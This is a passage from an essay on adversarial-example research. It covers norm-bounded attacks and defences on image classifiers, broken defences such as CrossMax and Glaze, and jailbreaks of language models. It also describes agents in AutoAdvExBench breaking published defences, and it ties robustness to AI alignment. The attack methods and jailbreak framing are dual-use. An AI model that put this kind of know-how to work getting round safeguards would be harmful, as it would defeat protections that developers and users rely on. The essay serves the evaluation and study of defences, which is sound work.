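2. For each variable, compute max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x). The result is 1 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and less in between.
3. Add up all the results. If the total reaches m + n, give the wrong label. Otherwise give the right one.

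The total at the starting point is m, so the network labels it correctly. The total can reach m + n only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition holds. An adversarial example therefore exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. So a fast method for deciding whether any given network is robust would also give a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

This result concerns the worst possible networks, and trained ones may be easier, but the difficulty also arises in practice. Each unit has two states, either outputting 0 or passing its input through. If the attacker's changes can't alter any of these states, the network is linear throughout the ball and the worst change is easy to find. If they can alter the states of k units, there may be 2ᵏ cases to check. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

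Norm balls are attractive to study because gradient-based search works well inside them. Rotations and shifts are easier to measure, since a tester can check them by brute force. In the 2024 talk, Carlini contrasts gradient-based search with finding bugs in ordinary software, where people have to find many of them one at a time. He estimates that two days are enough to tell whether a new defence against adversarial examples works.

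That is a real advantage, even though many published evaluations have turned out to be wrong. But measurement errors are now about as large as the progress. The *MeanSparse* network, which modifies the leading CIFAR-10 network, lost 2.2 points when it was tested with an attack suited to its design. The leading network is 2.6 points ahead of the best network of 2023. On CIFAR-100, the *MeanSparse* version first scored 44.78%, enough for first place, and then fell to 42.25%, just behind the leader.

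A precise measurement may still measure the wrong thing. Modern Descartes calls the reliance on norms a "streetlight error", after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The review complains that researchers carefully rule out adversarial examples within the norm bound, while examples just outside it are easy to find. RobustBench began with L∞ and L2 because they were "the most studied settings in the literature", and a public leaderboard gives people a reason to study them more.

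### What carried over

"A solution will help" can mean that a norm-robust network will also resist other attacks, or that the methods researchers develop for the norm-bounded problem will be useful elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues objected to the first claim, and much of the evidence supports them. One MNIST network learned to filter out faint pixels, which protected it against L∞ attacks but few others. On photographs, some robustness did carry over to unforeseen attacks, though training with larger perturbation budgets eventually reduced it.

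The methods have transferred better. Adversarial training needs only a way to search for harmful changes and a reason to believe that they preserve the label, so researchers could replace the norm ball with rotations or a perceptual distance and keep the rest of the method. Adversarial training is also used on language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of defence for these models: training on attacks that have already succeeded, training on changes to the model's internal activity, adding separate classifiers to catch bad inputs or outputs, and altering the input at random before the model reads it.

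The random alteration resembles randomized smoothing, but the smoothing theorem does not apply to it. The theorem guarantees a safe radius around an image, and there is no agreed way to measure distance between arbitrary texts. Rando and colleagues say that none of the four approaches provides formally quantifiable security.

The most valuable result of work on the norm-bounded problem is probably the habits of evaluation that carry over to other kinds of robustness. Carlini and colleagues insist that, whatever the reason for studying robustness, a defence needs a stated threat model and its designers must try to break it with attacks made for it. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) goes through thirteen defences, from the first reading of each paper to the final attack, so that others can learn how to develop such attacks. The norm bound helped researchers learn these habits because it leaves little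 room to argue about whether an attack succeeded. If a defence is said to withstand every change of up to 8/255, one misclassified image within that limit refutes the claim for that image. It is less clear that researchers needed so many papers on the norm-bounded problem to learn these habits.

Norm-bounded training also had an unintended effect. Of the alterations that Gaziv and colleagues tried, only those computed on adversarially trained networks changed what people saw, so these networks evidently rely more on features that matter to human vision. This somewhat supports the old hope that working on the toy problem would make networks better in general. But the same kind of network does worse on foggy images, and on the difficult images of Reznik and colleagues it agrees with people less often than people agree with each other.

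### Stepping stone or warning

Fort proposes a much more ambitious reason to solve the norm-bounded problem, as preparation for aligning general AI systems with human values. He argues that the two problems have the same form. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so developers teach a machine with examples. The machine then agrees with people on new photographs, even noisy ones. Yet near every image there are others that the machine gets wrong, which random testing would almost never find but a deliberate search easily finds. Human values are also hard to write down, developers also convey them indirectly, and a model that behaves well in ordinary tests may have failures of the same kind.

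Vision is a narrower problem with established benchmarks, so Fort sees it as a place to try out ideas. He also thinks researchers will have to solve it on the way to alignment. He expects little from adversarial training because he thinks it patches failures one at a time in a space too large for that, and he looks to biology instead. His classifier processes each image at several resolutions at once and combines predictions from different layers of the network.

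The analogy makes it reasonable to test ideas on vision, but it doesn't show that a solution would transfer. The several-resolutions idea relies on the fact that a picture of a tortoise still shows a tortoise when it is blurred or shrunk. Requests and plans have no obvious counterpart to this, so the idea might not help with them even if it worked perfectly on images. Combining predictions from several layers could transfer more easily. Whether a solution in vision helps with alignment depends on whether it relies on something specific to images, and no one can know that in advance.

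Fort supports his call to action with Carlini's remark that the field wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere". In the transcript of *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini's wording is milder. He describes "very limited progress on this one small problem", then warns his audience that their problem is harder and that they may have less time. His practical conclusion is nearly the opposite of Fort's. He tells alignment researchers "you're going to lose" if they define their task so that it strictly contains the adversarial example problem, and advises them to look for a task that does not contain it.

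Fort and Carlini agree that if solving alignment requires solving adversarial examples, then failing at adversarial examples means failing at alignment. Fort concludes that researchers should work on adversarial examples, while Carlini concludes that they should change the alignment problem so that it no longer includes them. Carlini's advice seems more prudent for anyone with a deadline, but it works only if the changed problem is still worth solving. He says that there are lots of ways to find such a problem but doesn't describe any.

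### From images to language models

Language models offer a test of what happens when researchers skip the norm-bounded problem. Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that the problems these models raise are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their clearest example is the jailbreak, text that gets a model to produce content its developers have tried to prevent.

| | Norm-bounded attacks on images | Jailbreaks |
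|---|---|---|
| Success | A wrong label | "Harmful" text, which has no formal definition |
| Allowed inputs | A ball around each image | Any text |
| Search | Gradients, which find better attacks than people do | Often skilled people, who still beat automated search |
| Checking the result | Compare two labels | A person or another language model must judge |

With images, the right answer depends on the starting picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, and it makes sense to allow only small changes to the original. Nobody set such a limit for text because instructions for making a bomb are unacceptable whatever the user typed first, so there is no starting point from which to measure a distance.

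*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), the expanded version of the paper, acknowledges that this should make the problem easier in some ways, because the model need only avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to sort every input correctly. When someone at the 2024 talk asked Carlini whether text might also be easier to defend than images, he agreed that it might, because an attacker can vary far fewer values in a text than in an image. But he doubted that anyone would be able to tell. He could test a defence for images in two days, but he thought no one in the world knew how to test one for language models.

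The 2026 paper also considers the reply that researchers are now studying real security instead of toy problems. Researchers could have defined a toy problem for text, for example by limiting the attacker to a fixed-length prefix or a few edits to a sentence, but they mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues grant that attacks on loosely defined targets are worth publishing when the harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend formal sub-problems like the norm ball, and they argue that if researchers can't make progress on those, they have "little hope" with broader ones.

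That inference would hold if the broader problem differed only in giving the attacker more options, but it may give the defender more options as well. A company can add filters, limit the number of attempts and block accounts, none of which the formal problem allows. The paper accepts that such protections have clearly reduced harm, but raises the concern that they also make a system too complicated and secretive for outsiders to test. That is a strong argument for having at least some problems that outsiders can test properly.

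### Necessity and the order of work

None of this turns on whether norm robustness is logically necessary. Suppose it is, and that researchers need a years to solve the norm-bounded problem. Suppose also that the real problem would take c years directly, or d years for someone who already has the norm-bounded solution. Starting with the ball saves time only if

a + d < c.

If norm-bounded robustness is necessary, anyone who solves the real problem will also have solved the norm-bounded one. But necessity doesn't determine how long either problem takes, or how much solving the norm-bounded one first would shorten the other. If the norm-bounded problem takes ten years and solving it shortens the real problem from twenty years to fifteen, solving it first adds five years in total. Researchers can learn something useful long before they solve the norm-bounded problem, so the better question is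 how much they learn from each further year of work on it.

Researchers have achieved other kinds of robustness without first solving the norm-bounded problem. Engstrom and colleagues made classifiers mostly robust to rotations by training them on rotated images. CLIP is robust to many new kinds of photograph but has no robustness to small norm-bounded changes. These goals are narrower than a fully robust classifier, which nobody knows how to reach directly, but the results count against the idea that the norm-bounded problem has to be solved first.

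Further work has probably become less productive as well. Tramèr's slide gives a count of more than 1,000 papers by 2019, when the CIFAR-10 score was close to 60%. Five years later, Carlini counted over 9,000, and the score had risen by 14 points. These counts are rough, and presumably many of the papers present attacks or deal with other matters. Still, one could consistently believe that the field was right to start with the norm ball but stayed with it too long.

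What researchers should do next depends on their goals. Gilmer and colleagues, quoted in Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019), suggest presenting defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning rather than to security, since errors that an optimiser finds "are still just errors and are worth removing". Catherine Olsson's essay *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* makes a similar distinction, and leaves open which lines of work on adversarial examples will yield lasting insights and which will lead nowhere. A commenter on the essay wonders whether researchers already think of small changes as a research problem and write about threats only to get their papers accepted.

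If the aim is security, there are serious alternatives to studying the norm ball. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* prioritizes models that defenders can update quickly after an unexpected attack. In the slides for *attacks that matter* (2021), Carlini urges researchers to study real systems, where the attacker may not know the model or how it processes the input, and where norms may not matter. He adds that he doesn't care whether a defence is robust so long as "we learn something new". By that standard, another half-point gain on the leaderboard may not be worth publishing, but a failed defence can be if researchers learn from it.

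## Partial defences and the standard for accepting them

A partial defence is one whose designers claim robustness only against a limited class of attacks. Every norm-bounded defence is partial, since its designers make no claim about larger changes. A successful attack disproves the designers' claim if it belongs to the class they named. Otherwise the claim may still be true, though perhaps too narrow to be of much use.

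### Narrow claims that hold and narrow claims that fail

Carlini and colleagues make this distinction a rule of evaluation. If a defence's designers claim it withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack has to stay within that limit to count as a break. Fooling the defence with L∞ changes below 0.1 is "important and useful research", because it shows that the defence may have limited use, but it doesn't count as a break because the designers never claimed to stop such changes.

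Applying the rule can require calculating the L2 size of a change. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.09 gives an L2 size of about 5, far outside the claim. Moving only 200 of them by 0.09 gives about 1.3, which is within the claim, so that attack would be a break even if the attacker considered only L∞.

Gilmer and colleagues fooled the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by drawing lines across digits. The lines exceeded the network's L∞ budget, so they did not refute its designers' claim of robustness within that budget.

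Designers can limit the size of the change or the number of times an attacker may query the model, but they can't assume that the attacker is unaware of the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for that assumption. They allow a defence to depend on a secret only if, like a cryptographic key, the owner can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each image meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

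Designers also can't choose which attack to defend against. A defence should be robust to every change up to a stated size, such as 8/255, and not just to those found by projected gradient descent, because another search may find a harmful change that it missed. A paper that sets a narrow threat model also shouldn't make broader claims elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues expect designers who claim security to describe a realistic attacker, and those who propose a general defence for images to test it against rotations, common corruptions and noise as well.

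### The objection that strict standards stall the field

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) complains that conference reviewers reject a defence unless its results are amazing and it works under every threat model. He thinks that practically any paper claiming this much is wrong, while good papers with more restricted threat models never get accepted. He thinks progress requires accepting these papers, because "waiting for the one paper that solves it all isn't going to work."

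This complaint deserves some weight because it is unexpected from someone who has spent years breaking defences. But he gives no figures on rejected papers, and "every threat model" must be an exaggeration, because he and three colleagues had just broken thirteen defences from the leading machine-learning conferences whose designers had claimed robustness only to norm-bounded changes. Perhaps reviewers resist even narrower claims, such as robustness against an attacker who can't see the model.

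Another argument is that even a limited defence raises attackers' costs. This is a reconstruction, not the stated position of a particular author. Suppose that finding a way past a defence costs F, that the attacker then succeeds N times, and that each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s. The average cost of a success is

F/N + c/s.

A defence that lowers s from 100% to 25% makes the second term four times as large. Raising only F has little effect on an attacker who can reuse the method. Carlini estimates that two days are enough to test a new image defence, which gives a rough value for F. Two eight-hour days spread over 10,000 successes come to about six seconds per success.

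AI agents may reduce F further. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked them to produce images that fool it. At first the best agent broke 21% of 51 implementations from published research. A later version reports that a group of agents together broke 37%, and newer models can presumably break more. The group broke 87% of 24 defences that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had rewritten as exercises for a self-study course. The two sets contain different defences, but the gap suggests that untidy research code was a large part of what stopped the agents, and rewriting the code removes that obstacle.

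### The record of broken defences

The main reply to the stalling objection is that most of the disputed defences added no robustness at all, so they were not small steps forward. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The paper's attacks still defeated all thirteen defences it examined, using only known techniques and staying within each stated threat model. For most of them, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence.

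The team picked the thirteen defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail overall. But it chose them before knowing the outcome and reported on all of them. Twelve of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

One of the thirteen defences, *k-Winners Take All*, looks strong but isn't. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the network's predictions change abruptly and an attacker can no longer follow the gradient to find adversarial examples. The designers intended this effect, but those examples still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different search method.

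Some designers combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. If a defence makes attacks fail during training, the network is not trained on the harmful changes it is supposed to learn from.

The four researchers took two months to break the thirteen defences. In his essay, Carlini was gloomy about what they had learned, because the defences failed in the same ways as earlier ones. He partly blamed incentives. A designer who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, so designers have little reason to try hard to break their own work. This supports part of the stalling objection, since designers would have less to lose from a serious attack if conferences accepted modest or negative results.

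Four years later, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) described a defence whose published results were mathematically impossible. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST against L∞ changes of up to 0.5. Changes that large let an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. A classifier must give that square a single label, which is right for only about one digit in ten. The designers also reported 83% accuracy on clean images and 94% under attack, but accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

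Carlini reduced the defence's accuracy to zero by changing one line of the evaluation code. The designers revised the defence twice, and each time another one-line change broke it. By then he had broken more than thirty published defences and, by his own estimate, spent nearly a quarter of his life on such work. He writes that most defences in security get broken eventually, so he isn't asking for perfection. He does expect that breaking a defence will require some new idea, and that a reviewer will notice when a result is impossible.

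Some of this effort was useful because researchers learned about gradient masking by breaking the early defences, but they learn much less from the tenth defence to fail for the same reason than from the first.

### *Ensemble everything everywhere*

The several-resolutions classifier that Fort proposed as a step towards AI alignment is a more instructive case, because both the original claim and the first attempt to refute it were wrong. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, copy each CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and add random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The network classifies the copies together, and many of its layers produce a prediction of their own. A procedure called CrossMax combines these predictions:

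1. Each layer gives every class a score. Subtract the layer's highest score from all of its scores, so that no layer can dominate the result.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that no class can win through a single extreme score.
3. Take each class's third-highest remaining score, and return the class for which this is largest.

The purpose is to force an attacker to mislead several layers at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the whole network label a dog as a car, many of the intermediate layers still predict "dog".

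At a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and no adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, higher than any on the leaderboard. The attacks also produced recognisable pictures of the target class instead of noise, which they took as a sign of robustness.

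Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with its public code and got similar results under AutoAttack, 62% and 48%. They could not test the larger and adversarially trained networks, which were not public. To check whether the original attack was strong enough to trust, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack again. It succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

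Their own attack exploited the fact that CrossMax hides the useful gradients. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, searched for image changes that fooled this simpler network, and tried the resulting images on the full defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise, refined the images against the full defence, and repeated the last stage several times.

| Attack on the public version (L∞, 8/255) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
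|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Full attack, first version (exceeded the budget) | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Full attack, corrected | 11% | 14% |

Fort discovered that the first version of the full attack mistakenly measured each round's budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Over twenty rounds, the total change could reach 160/255. Under the rule on threat models, an attack of that size doesn't count against a defence that claims robustness to changes of up to 8/255. Carlini had helped write both that rule and the attack paper. Tramèr, another co-author of the paper, apologised publicly in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues corrected the figures and gave the paper a milder title, *Evaluating the Robustness of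 the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

The corrected attack still refutes the results for the public version of the defence by a wide margin. Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had independently described a similar way around CrossMax. But the attack's original results wrongly suggested that almost no robustness was left. A classifier that always returns the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so 11% on CIFAR-10 is close to worthless, while 14% on CIFAR-100 is a small but real gain, unless a better attack removes it. Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers.

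If Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed only 14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, this attack would not have refuted their claim. The leading adversarially trained network reaches about 43%, but training it took far more data and computation. A method that achieves a third of that robustness with much less data and computation might well be worth a paper.

### When a broken defence harms its users

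Overstated claims waste researchers' time, but they can do more harm to people who act on them. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) discusses Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago that adds faint noise to artists' pictures to hinder image generators. Carlini and colleagues found ways to remove this noise.

Carlini's concern is that nobody can repair the protection on an artist's pictures once other people have downloaded them, whereas a website's operator can fix a security hole for all its users at once. Someone who wants to train on the pictures can store them and wait for an attack that breaks the protection. The defence therefore has to withstand future attacks as well as present ones.

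This mainly harms artists who would have kept their pictures private without the tool, but published them because it seemed strong. Artists who would have published anyway lose little, and may gain if some developers don't bother to remove the noise. A company can be harmed in the same way if it puts a classifier to a riskier use because it trusts the defence. An honest statement of what a partial defence can do would prevent much of this harm, although users may not read it.

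### One confident error

Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) proposed nearly the opposite standard in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They described a contest in which a single mistake would defeat a defence. Classifiers would have to distinguish birds from bicycles. Attackers would have full access to each classifier and could submit any photograph, provided every human judge agreed it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle.

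A classifier could also abstain. To enter, it had to answer at least 80% of a set of clean images and get all of those answers right. After that it could abstain on any number of images, but one confident wrong answer on a valid image would break it. The first defence to go unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money, and the other half was reserved for successful attackers.

Brown and Olsson (2018) announced the contest in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, posted on Google's research blog that September. It was to begin with a warm-up against three fixed attacks: L∞ noise, L2 noise, and rotations and shifts. The project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on every test. It also carries a notice, dated to April 2020 by a copy of the page at Ecosyste.ms, that the organisers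 were checking the entry and "preparing to launch" the main contest. The project's code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, and the main contest apparently never opened.

Success in the warm-up is weak evidence of how an entry would have done in the contest itself. Brown and colleagues showed that a trivial trick could stop both noise attacks by adding random noise to the image and reporting every answer with complete confidence. The noise disrupts one attack, and the constant confidence gives the other no signal to guide its search.

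The main contest would have been extremely demanding. An attacker could simply try ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles, as in the test-set attack. If the classifier is confidently wrong on 1 in 10,000 of them, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding an error among 50,000 photographs. For an even chance of making no confident errors on a million photographs, the classifier's rate of such errors would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. Attackers could also do much better than choosing pictures at random.

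A classifier that passed the contest would have been impressive, but one with a single error in ten million would have failed just like one with an error in a thousand. The stalling objection is strongest here, because researchers could improve a defence ten-thousandfold without changing the result. Brown and colleagues tried to make the problem manageable by limiting the task to two classes and allowing classifiers to abstain, rather than by restricting the attacker as norm-bounded research does.

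### Filters that attackers can beat

Nobody expects a spam filter to satisfy the one-error rule. Carlini and colleagues (2019) list spam and malware filters among the systems that attackers have reason to fool, and people use both even though some spam and malware gets through. Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on how many times the attacker needs to succeed.

Suppose a spammer pays $50 to send a million messages and makes one $20 sale for every 100,000 that arrive. Without a filter, ten sales bring in $200, for a profit of $150. A filter that blocks 99% of the messages still lets 10,000 through, but it cuts the expected income to $2, so the spammer loses $48.

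Suppose an attacker wants to get a malicious program onto one computer in a company. If the malware filter blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. The same accuracy that stops the spammer only delays this attacker. These numbers are illustrative, and a spammer who learns how to get past the filter will get much more than 1% of messages through.

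Filters also have an advantage over Glaze because the operator can update them. A trick that works today may fail next week, which limits how often an attacker can reuse it. In the earlier formula, updates keep N small, so the attacker has to incur F repeatedly. A fixed image classifier has no such protection once an attack on it is public.

A filter that blocked every email would stop all spam, so a good filter must also let legitimate messages through. Designers need to measure the two kinds of error separately, and how much each matters depends on the use. Carlini and colleagues note that the defenders of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Narrowing a claim this way is legitimate, provided the designers also report how many harmless programs the detector blocks.

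### A test for partial defences

These cases suggest four conditions that a partial defence should meet to be worth accepting:

1. Its designers state in advance what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and make no broader claim elsewhere.
2. The claimed level of robustness survives adaptive attacks, by people who know how the defence works and try hard to defeat it.
3. It has no hidden loss elsewhere. The designers report accuracy on clean images, false alarms and performance under other likely changes, so that users can judge whether the gain is worth the loss.
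4. Someone has measured what the defence costs an attacker, in time, money or failed attempts, compared with the easiest attack that remains.

The first two are enough to make a narrow claim credible, which may be all a scientific paper needs. The other two determine whether anyone should use the defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and not very harmful, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

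The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues meets the first condition and very nearly meets the second. AutoAttack has lowered its robust accuracy by less than 2 points from the figure reported in 2017. Mądry and colleagues also reported the loss of clean accuracy, but other researchers discovered the loss of accuracy in fog. The public version of *Ensemble everything everywhere* meets the first condition but fails the second.

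The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet. An attacker who has to alter a particular photograph by no more than 8/255 will fail against Mądry and colleagues' network almost half the time, but one who can choose the photograph will find an error sooner than against an ordinary network. The defence therefore hinders the first attacker and helps the second, and robust accuracy measures only the first effect. Designers could measure both by letting informed attackers choose their own methods and reporting how many hours and queries they need with and without the defence.
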